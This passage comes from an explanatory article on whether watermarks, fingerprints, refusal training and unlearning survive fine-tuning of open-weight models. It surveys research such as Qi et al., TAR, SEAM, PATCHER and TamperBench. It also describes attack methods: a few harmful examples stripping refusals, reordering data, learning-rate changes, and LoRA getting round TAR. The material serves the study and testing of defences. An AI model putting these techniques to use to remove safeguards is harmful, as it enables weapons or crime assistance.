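# Can watermarks, refusals and unlearning survive fine-tuning of open-weight models?

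## What it means for a property to persist in open weights

In research on open-weight language models, persistence is how well a property that a developer built into a model's weights survives other people's changes to them. The property may be a statistical mark in the model's text, a secret response that proves ownership, a tendency to refuse harmful requests, or a lack of knowledge about a dangerous subject. Anyone who downloads the model and trains it further may destroy the property, on purpose or by accident.

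Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the result of this computation. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Developers set the weights by training the model. In each training step, software measures how badly the model predicts a batch of example text and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. Pretraining starts from random weights and repeats this step over trillions of tokens, which accounts for most of the cost and most of the model's knowledge. Later training uses far less data and turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions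 and refuses some requests.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights for download, so that anyone can copy, run and change the model. Such models are widely used. In July 2026 they held the top five places by weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI systems, according to Axios in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers give up much of their control when they publish a model's weights. A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an update of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over three million downloads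 a month, because nobody can recall the copies. Users can also switch off any filter that ships alongside the weights, so any property the developer wants to keep has to be in the weights themselves.

### How people change a released model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a modest number of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Training adjusts only the 131,072 numbers in B and A, less than 1% as many as in W. LoRA is very popular because this saves a lot of memory.

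*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) identifies three common kinds of change besides fine-tuning, based on a survey of the literature and of popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Quantization stores each weight with less precision to save memory. For example, 2.8 trillion weights take 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case as a weighted average, (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' weights and t is between 0 and 1. Researchers often test a watermark by merging the marked model with its unmarked original. This test is harsh and slightly artificial, since anyone who had the unmarked original would not need to merge the two.

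Distillation instead trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher generated or, if its trainer has the teacher's weights, from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The teacher's weights don't change, and a property survives in the student only if the student learns it from the teacher's outputs.

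### Four properties and the people who want them gone

A watermark lets the holder of a secret key recognise a model's text. Suppose the key marks a quarter of the vocabulary as favoured at each position. Ordinary text of 200 tokens will contain about 50 favoured tokens, and 80 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Most text watermarks rely on software that raises the model's probabilities for favoured tokens before sampling each token. This fails for open weights because, as Gloaguen and colleagues point out, users can skip this step and sample from the original probabilities. A weight-level watermark changes the weights so that the model itself assigns higher probabilities to favoured tokens. Spammers and propagandists would want to remove it, and so might businesses that don't want their text identified as machine-generated.

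European law has added to the demand for such marks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form, from 2 August 2026 for new systems and from 2 December 2026 for those already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) apply this duty to open-source AI systems but not to bare models, whose providers are only encouraged to add marks at the model level. Under the voluntary code that accompanies the law, watermarks should withstand removal attempts, and a provider may rely on a mark added by the maker of the underlying model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's open model therefore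 has reason to want a mark that is already in the weights when it downloads them and that survives its own fine-tuning.

Fingerprints help owners identify products derived from their models, but they don't show who wrote a given text. The developer trains the model on secret pairs of triggers and responses, so that it gives an odd answer to an odd phrase known only to the developer. The owner can test a rival's product just by querying it, and if the product gives that answer, the owner has evidence that it derives from the original model. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, merging, distillation and filters that suppress the response among the threats to this evidence. Researchers often call these planted responses "model watermarks", a term easily confused with watermarks in text. People who want to remove a fingerprint have typically broken the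 licence or stolen the weights.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with crime or weapons. Developers show it examples of such requests with polite refusals, or reward it for refusing. The knowledge needed to answer generally stays in the model, but the model becomes less likely to provide it. Some people remove refusals to get harmful help, while others find that a model refuses too much, and researchers sometimes need a model that answers everything. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

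Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The developer picks a forget set of examples of what the model should lose and a retain set of examples of what it should keep. The developer then trains the model to do badly on the forget set while maintaining its performance on the retain set. In a relearning attack, someone who wants the removed knowledge, such as a person hoping to use the model for weapons work, fine-tunes the model to restore it.

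### The removal game

All four cases can be described as one game. A developer releases weights θ that have some property, together with a test for it and a pass mark. Another party then changes the weights to θ′ within a budget T. That party wins if θ′ fails the test and the model is still useful, meaning it scores above some floor on ordinary tasks. Without the floor, the game would be trivial, because anyone can erase a watermark by replacing the weights with random numbers.

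Removal cost is the smallest expenditure that wins:

R(θ) = min { cost of the change from θ to θ′ : θ′ fails the test and usefulness(θ′) ≥ floor }

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, developed a version of this game for refusals and harmful capabilities. They let f measure how harmful a model is and let the defender choose the highest acceptable value, φ. A model has strong resistance if f stays at or below φ however many training steps the attacker takes. It has weak resistance if f eventually passes φ, but only after more steps than the attacker's budget allows. The defended model must also remain about as capable as the undefended one, and the defence must work against harmful examples that the developer never saw. An optional condition, which they call trainability, is that the model can still learn harmless new tasks at the usual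 speed. They include it because, if a defence blocks all fine-tuning, people with harmless projects will try to undo it.

Anyone who can afford to train a new model from scratch can have one without the watermark, fingerprint or refusals, and with whatever knowledge the developer tried to remove. Removing a property from released weights therefore never has to cost more than training a new model, and a removal cost means little unless it is compared with that limit. OpenAI put the training run for gpt-oss-120b at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which comes to about $4 million at $2 an hour. Thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues observe. A defence that made removal a hundred times more expensive would be a real technical advance, but removal would still cost only thousands of dollars. The limit may be even lower for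 watermarks and fingerprints, since a person who wants unmarked text can download a comparable model that never had a mark.

Removal cost is harder to measure than to define. Researchers count tokens, training steps, computing time or human effort, which are hard to convert into one another because a single step may process eight examples or eight hundred. The result also depends on the training settings, since a defence that holds at one learning rate may have a much lower removal cost at another. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) treats control over these settings, within a training budget, as part of any realistic account of the attacker. Finally, removal cost is defined as a minimum over all possible changes, but an experiment can try only some of them. A successful attack therefore sets an upper limit on the removal cost, while a failed attack leaves open whether a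 different one would have succeeded with the same resources.

### Who changes the weights

Much depends on who is fine-tuning the model, and research often treats three different situations as one. Most people who fine-tune an open model aren't trying to remove anything. They want it to answer questions about their products or to fit on a smaller computer. Gloaguen and colleagues based their "durability" requirement on these users, arguing that a watermark fails in most realistic settings if ordinary edits destroy it. *OpenStamp* (2026) likewise distinguishes fine-tuning meant to erase a watermark from the instruction tuning and quantization that users commonly apply.

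Other people want to remove the property but don't know how the developer added it, so they fine-tune in the standard way. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), one adversary trains the model conventionally, while a better-informed one tries to infer which layers or secret triggers carry the mark and concentrates the training there. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues urge researchers to devise such attacks against their own defences. For a defence designed against attackers who follow the slope of the error, as ordinary training does, they suggest trying Newton's method, which also uses the slope's rate of change. Developers who publish their methods should expect adaptive attackers, and a defence that works only while it stays secret may not last.

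*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into two regimes. In the safety regime there is no adversary. The developer wants to prevent accidental misuse and make safeguards harder to remove by mistake, perhaps partly to limit liability, and anything that slows harmful training helps. In the security regime there are motivated attackers with varying skill and money, and the developer needs assurance against the capable ones. The paper includes a theorem on how such attackers can undo a whole class of defences that slow training, and the researchers doubt that even a substantial training cost would stop a state that wanted weapons. Attackers who do not know the defence do not fit neatly into either regime. They have the motives of the security regime but use the same methods as ordinary users, so a defence that stops them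 has been shown to work mainly in the safety regime.

### An invented example

In an example with made-up numbers, a developer uses one million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to build a model, then releases it with a watermark and a habit of refusing harmful requests. The watermark passes if a detector flags at least 80 of 100 texts that the model writes. The refusal habit passes if the model declines at least 180 of 200 harmful requests. The model counts as useful if it scores at least 67 on a general benchmark. Anyone who changes the model can use up to 100 GPU-hours.

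| Who trains the model further | GPU-hours | Texts flagged (of 100) | Requests refused (of 200) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 98 | 196 | 70 |
| A shop, on its customer emails | 5 | 86 | 150 | 71 |
| A spammer with a reckless learning rate | 2 | 4 | – | 41 |
| A spammer who does not know the watermarking method | 40 | 30 | – | 68 |
| A spammer who knows the method | 8 | 30 | – | 69 |
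| Someone who wants harmful answers | 0.5 | – | 10 | 70 |

The shop unintentionally breaks the model's refusals but leaves the watermark in place. The reckless spammer erases the watermark but loses the game, because the model is no longer much use. Among the attacks in the table, the one that removes the watermark with the least compute takes 8 GPU-hours, or 0.0008% of the original training compute. A researcher who tested only the attack by the spammer who lacks inside knowledge would have estimated 40 GPU-hours, five times as many.

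Half a GPU-hour of fine-tuning is enough to remove the model's refusals. Suppose the developer adds tamper-resistant training, which is extra training before release that tries to make later harmful fine-tuning slow or useless, and this raises the compute needed a hundredfold, to 50 GPU-hours. If 190 refusals now remain after the shop's five hours of training, the defence has worked in the safety regime. But the person who wants harmful answers still has 50 GPU-hours to spare, so they can still remove the refusals.

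## Refusals in open chat models and the attempt to make them tamper-resistant

Developers use thousands or even millions of training examples to teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that ten examples could undo much of this training. They paired harmful requests with replies that complied, then fine-tuned two models on the pairs: Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid service. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 other harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies rated 5.

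| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| 10 examples of obedience (worst result) | 0% → 72.1% | 0% → 87.3% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

The attack with ten harmful examples took five training steps on Llama and cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The obedience examples contained nothing harmful, but they taught the model that it was an agent that always does what the user asks, and this obedience extended to harmful requests. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and answers, similar to what a business might use to adapt a model.

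Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. The model may forget some of its earlier training, or training it to be more helpful may work against training it to be harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmfulness rose substantially in every case when researchers fine-tuned five copies of each model on each dataset, changing only the random seed. The size of the rise depended partly on the seed. One small Llama model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1.

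People who want to keep a model's refusals can add examples of refusing to their fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Adding 500 to the Alpaca dataset lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. This helps businesses that would otherwise weaken refusals by accident, but someone who wants to remove the refusals will leave the extra examples out.

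### Why a few training steps are enough

Suppose a model with no refusal training begins its reply to some harmful request with "Sure" 60% of the time. Refusal training cuts this to 0.1% without changing the probabilities of any later tokens. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every harmful answer that begins with "Sure" is now 600 times less likely. The model looks safe, but restoring that one probability would make all of those answers as likely as before.

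Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training works largely by changing the opening words of a model's reply. The pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, which had never learned to refuse, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers made each reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned from ordinary text how a sentence that begins with an apology tends to continue, so refusal training could get nearly all of its effect by changing those first words.

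To see whether it does, the researchers compared refusal-trained models with their pretrained versions, token by token, over a set of harmful answers. At each position they computed the KL divergence:

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the refusal-trained and the pretrained model assign to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero if the two models agree completely. D was much larger for the first few tokens of a harmful answer than for later ones, so once the answer was under way, the refusal-trained model predicted much the same text as the pretrained model, which had never learned to refuse. This suggests that the knowledge was still in place.

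The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has started a harmful reply. People who write example replies don't start explaining a crime and then break off to refuse. When developers instead train the model by scoring its own replies, its replies to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, so the training rarely penalises what the model would write after a harmful opening.

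Fine-tuning on harmful examples reverses the change that safety training made to the start of the reply. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The model's error was highest at the start of the reply, so training corrected the opening tokens most. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Refusal training can extend beyond the opening of the reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and the models better withstood attacks that supply the opening of the reply. Those attacks don't change the weights, however. Fine-tuning can change later tokens too, so deeper refusals may only increase the number of training steps needed to remove them. Qi and colleagues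 also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much the opening tokens change. Refusals persisted better under this method, but anyone with the open weights can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

### How TAR trains against a simulated attack

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a training method in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model and adjusts it so that the attacks fail. They applied it to refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to the unlearning of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity knowledge.

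The unlearning version starts with a conventional safeguard, which pushes the model's internal activations towards random values whenever it reads text from the forget set. Then come 750 rounds of the following procedure:

1. *Inner loop.* The software copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The result is attack(θ). For biosecurity there are six such attacks, which differ in their data and settings.
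2. *Outer loss.* The software runs the attacked copy on forget-set text that the attack did not use. It computes a tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, which is low if the attack has failed.
3. *Retain loss.* On harmless text, the software computes L_retain for the original weights. This is the ordinary prediction error plus the squared distance between the model's internal activations and their values before TAR began.
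4. *Update.* The software discards the attacked copies and shifts θ slightly to reduce the total loss.

The total loss is

λ_TR · L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where the first term is an average over the simulated attacks. The two λs set the balance between resisting attacks and staying useful. For biosecurity they are 4 and 1.

Calculating exactly how the attacked weights depend on θ would require backpropagating through all 64 steps of each attack, which takes too much computation for a model of this size. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore write attack(θ) = θ + δ and treat the displacement δ as a constant, which lets them compute the gradient of the outer loss at θ + δ and apply it directly to θ.

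The choice of outer loss was crucial. A model trained to maximise the attacker's prediction error learned to make the error jump at the start of the attack, after which it quickly fell again. TAR instead maximises entropy, −Σ p(v) log p(v), which measures how evenly the attacked model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so entropy can reach log 128,256 ≈ 11.76, when every token is equally likely. With this loss, the simulated attacker's error eventually stayed high throughout the 64 steps. The refusal version uses a loss that is low if the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

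Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity version with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to bioweapons. Guessing scores about 25%, and the original Llama model scored 70.5%. RMU, an earlier unlearning method, lowered this to 31.2%, but 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, raised it back to 64.9% on average. With TAR, the score was 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% after them. TAR also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 67.3% to 54.7%. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training on economics texts raised the model's economics score by five percentage points and its WMDP-Bio score by only two.

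TAR did much less for refusals. After attacks with 541 harmful conversations, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. Before any attack, the TAR model complied with more harmful requests than the ordinary model, 31.4% compared with 14.7%. Its score for conversation quality also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

TAR's resistance depended heavily on which attacks the developers had simulated. One two-stage attack raised the WMDP-Bio score of an early version to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step variant of that attack to the inner loop, the full-length attack reached only 29.7%. Developers can therefore patch a known weakness, but an adaptive attacker will look for one they missed. For example, the simulated attacks changed all of the model's weights, and the finished model was noticeably weaker against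 LoRA.

### SEAM and models that spoil themselves

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) proposes a method called SEAM, which lets harmful fine-tuning go ahead but makes it ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient (the slope with respect to the weights) of the model's error on harmful examples, and g_u the gradient of its error on useful ones. A harmful training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η g_h. To a first approximation, it changes the error on useful tasks by

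−η (g_h · g_u)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and harmful training does not make the model less useful. SEAM trains the model until the gradients oppose each other. The product is then negative, so each step towards harmful answers increases the error on useful tasks. In the removal game, the attacker removes the refusals, but the model falls below the usefulness floor.

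The researchers report that SEAM worked against a range of attacks, including several adaptive ones. But the formula describes an attacker who trains only on harmful examples, and a more careful attacker would also try to keep the error on useful examples low to preserve the model's capabilities. The researchers leave such attacks to future work. SEAM also relies on one set of useful examples, Alpaca in their tests, to represent everything an attacker might want to keep.

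TAR has a similar side effect. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR prevented an attack from restoring the forbidden knowledge, the attacked model also did badly on harmless questions. They regard this as a problem for the attacker, but acknowledge that it could hurt ordinary users whose fine-tuning data happens to include some forget-set text.

### The independent re-test

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this claim and that of RepNoise, an earlier defence by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues that pushes a model's internal activations for harmful material towards random noise. They used the developers' published models and attacked them only by fine-tuning, which both defences were supposed to withstand.

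Their smallest change was to repeat each attack five times with the training examples in a different random order. For TAR, they repeated three attacks from the original paper. Two had reportedly failed completely, and the third had raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the re-test, the attacker's best run of five exceeded 60% for all three. RepNoise held up no better. At two of the three learning rates tested, the attacker's best run of five left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one. An attacker who fails can try again, so if a defence fails in one run out of five, removing it takes about five times as much compute.

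The attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with Hugging Face's standard software. The gradients became very large in the first few steps of an attack, and the researchers suspect that TAR sometimes succeeded because the resulting jumps in the weights ruined the model. A small change to the training schedule prevented most of this, and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning then recovered most of the lost score every time.

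Other results cast doubt on whether TAR had removed any knowledge. The WMDP-Bio score largely recovered even after fine-tuning on the model's retain set, which shouldn't have contained what the model was meant to forget. The first published TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, but more than 45% when researchers asked the questions as chat messages and people or GPT-4o read the answers from its free-form replies. A corrected model no longer had this weakness, but it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. RepNoise similarly lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

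Qi and colleagues also criticise how the TAR results were reported. The main figure was an average over 28 "adversaries", 20 of which were the same fine-tuning attack on the same dataset with different settings. Such an average can look good even if some attacks succeed completely, and an attacker needs only one that works. The original results already showed LoRA largely breaking the safeguard, but the paper's security claims did not emphasise this. Qi and colleagues would like developers to make narrower claims, as safe manufacturers do. A safe rated TL-15, for example, can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

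Tamirisa and colleagues replied in an appendix to a revised version of their paper. They found that their retain set contained a large amount of forget-set text, which explained the weakness to chat-style questions, and they trained new models on cleaned data. They also found that a software fault had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks presented examples in orders already used in training. After fixing the fault, they saw the same variation at 1,000 steps as in the re-test, but resistance at 500 steps was consistent across different orders. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, and the scores given above come from it. However, Qi and colleagues had already used the corrected model for most of their tests, so cleaning the data does not answer their main findings. The reply also does not discuss the change to the training schedule.

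Random variation is still a problem for this kind of research. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026), RepNoise appeared to beat a newer defence called BECON in two single-seed tests. When the researchers ran one of these tests with three seeds, RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON's stayed between 24.6 and 27.5, so RepNoise did better only with the first seed.

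### TamperBench

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested defences against the same nine attacks: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six kinds of harmful fine-tuning and one that alters the model's internal activations while it runs. For each combination of model and attack, they used software to try 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This comes much closer to the minimum in the definition of removal cost than a handful of fixed attacks would. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores replies from 0 to 1 according to whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are.

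Without the usefulness floor, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, produced one whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model might comply with every request but still be of little help to a criminal.

All 21 models in the main comparison failed, with the most effective attack on each raising its harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Greater size gave no protection in a smaller set of tests, where fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples raised the score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

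Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12, but before any attack its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, though some came from the TAR model's failure to follow the required answer format. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Most made little difference to harmfulness after an attack. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1, yet harmful fine-tuning still worked.

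The defences did better against a much weaker attack, in which at most 2% of the data was harmful and training stopped after 64 steps. Booster, a defence meant to make a model insensitive to harmful examples, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 once the researchers had tuned its settings. A version of TAR cut the harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every model with either defence scored at least 0.82. In the safety regime, these methods may therefore help a developer who worries about customers with slightly contaminated data, but they offer very little in the security regime.

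### Simulating longer attacks

One possible reason for these failures is that the simulated attacks are too weak. TAR simulates attacks of 64 steps, but a real attacker can take thousands. AntiDote, which Sanyal and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a second neural network to generate its simulated attacks. This network learns to produce harmful LoRA additions, and the model learns to stay safe when they are attached. The developer alternates between training the two, so the attacks adapt as the defence improves. But AntiDote simulates only LoRA attacks, and an attacker who has the model's weights can change all of the weights directly.

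*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates long attacks on all the weights. To make this affordable, it uses each attack many times. PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the real model on safe replies for k steps, using the loss

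α L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_safe(θ)

The first term rewards the model for giving safe replies with the attack added to its weights, and the second rewards it for giving safe replies without the attack. Suppose a developer wants 750 defence steps and simulated attacks of 1,000 steps each. Running a new attack for every defence step would take 750,000 attack steps. Reusing each attack for 50 defence steps would take 15 attacks, or 15,000 attack steps.

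The researchers also give a theoretical argument for longer simulations. Let T_train be the length of the simulated attack and T_test that of the real one, and let σ be the relative error in the direction in which the defence moves the weights. For a small learning rate η, they prove that

σ ≤ η [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)] + terms of order η²

M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the ratio between the gradients' sizes. Longer simulations shrink the second term in the brackets, which disappears when T_train equals T_test. Reusing an attack adds an error of order η² that grows with k, so moderate reuse does little harm. But the first term remains and grows with T_test, which the attacker chooses. The proof also assumes the simulated attack uses the same data and learning rate as the real one.

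In experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, PATCHER's benefit depended on the attacker's data. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the PATCHER model gave harmful replies to 26.5% of a standard set of requests, compared with 58.6% for a model with ordinary safety training. With a second dataset, the figures were 57.3% and 71.1%. The paper's headline claim, that PATCHER cuts attack success by 53% to 68% relative to the next-best method, comes from the first dataset. On the second, the reduction on one benchmark was about 6%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training throughout, although the PATCHER researchers ran this test of a rival method themselves, on a much smaller model. TamperBench's published results don't cover PATCHER, AntiDote or SEAM.

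### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the refusals and tried to find out how much that person would gain. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They gave it web browsing for biology and trained it to solve hacking challenges for cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

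The test was unusual for its time. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading developers of open models were thoroughly testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed. It also noted that Meta generally published no figures on dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

This kind of argument is sturdier than any of the defences above because it does not depend on refusals surviving. But it works only while the model is too weak to be dangerous without refusals. Hossain and colleagues point out that leading developers of closed models have warned that their models may be crossing dangerous thresholds, and that the best open models are only several months behind.

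## Unlearned hazardous knowledge and how quickly it returns

Because fine-tuning removes refusals so easily, developers have also tried to remove the knowledge that a model needs to answer harmful requests. Biosecurity is a common test case, with scientific papers as the text to be unlearned. Several methods lower a model's WMDP-Bio score nearly to the level of guessing with little damage to its other abilities. But a few dozen steps of fine-tuning often restore the score, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

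### Three unlearning methods

Gradient difference runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. It minimises

L = −L_forget + α L_retain

where L_forget and L_retain are the model's prediction errors on the forget and retain sets, and α sets the importance of the retain set. With α = 0, the method becomes gradient ascent. The error on a single token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. This is 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 6.9 when p is 0.001, and it has no upper limit. Training can therefore keep pushing the error up long after the model has stopped answering correctly, which damages the rest of the model. A variant called negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes less hard as p falls, so the model deteriorates much more slowly, as Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning.

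Entropy maximisation makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uninformative as possible. It minimises

L = −H_forget + α L_retain

where H_forget is the average entropy on forget-set text, the same quantity that TAR maximises in its simulated attacks. Entropy has a ceiling, so the forget term cannot grow without limit as it does in gradient difference.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal activations instead of its output. It minimises

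L = ‖h(x_f) − c u‖² + α ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

averaged over forget-set text x_f and retain-set text x_r. Here h is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same vector before unlearning, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its length. The first term replaces the activations for hazardous text with noise, which leaves the later layers nothing useful to work with. The second term keeps the activations for other text where they were.

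None of these losses measures what the weights contain. Gradient difference and entropy maximisation depend only on the output probabilities, so any change that spoils those probabilities satisfies them, even one to the last few layers that leaves the facts intact in earlier ones. RMU trains only a few consecutive layers and leaves the other weights unchanged.

Experiments suggest that gradient ascent leaves the knowledge in the model. Ren and colleagues describe one in which researchers compared a model's activations for three groups of invented facts: some it had unlearned, some it had kept and some it had never seen. If the model had forgotten the unlearned facts, it should have processed them like the ones it had never seen. Instead, their activations formed a separate cluster far from the other two groups. When the researchers put an unlearned question and an ordinary question in the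 same prompt, the model did badly on the ordinary one as well. Gradient ascent had apparently trained the model to recognise the forbidden material and respond with errors. In another study, an automated search for misleading text to add to the prompt recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge without changing the weights.

### Removing a capability and deleting personal data

Much of the work on unlearning began with a different problem. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, and a company may have already trained a model on it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, give the usual formal standard for such a request:

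Unlearn(θ, D_f) ≈ A(D \ D_f)

D is the full training data, D_f is the part to delete and A is the training algorithm. Ideally, nobody could distinguish the unlearned model from one retrained with A on D without D_f. Retraining is expensive, but it gives a clear target.

Developers often lack such a target when they want to remove a dangerous capability, because they don't know which documents taught it to the model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats this case as a separate goal, called output suppression. The developer tries to make the forbidden outputs unlikely while changing the model's other outputs as little as possible.

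A model can do well by the standard of suppression and badly by that of deletion. In TOFU, a benchmark for deletion, researchers fine-tune a model on facts about fictitious authors and then try to make it forget some of them. McKinney and colleagues measured how many words of the correct answers about these authors still appeared in the models' replies. A model that had never seen the authors scored 0.41, because a plausible wrong answer shares many words with the right one. After unlearning with gradient difference, the score was 0.07. The method suppressed the answers thoroughly but failed as deletion, because the replies no longer resembled those of a model that had never seen the data.

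Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be good enough for many commercial products, provided the model doesn't reproduce the unwanted material in expected use. That is reasonable when the developer runs the model, but the expected use of an open-weight model includes fine-tuning.

### A test that separates hiding from erasing

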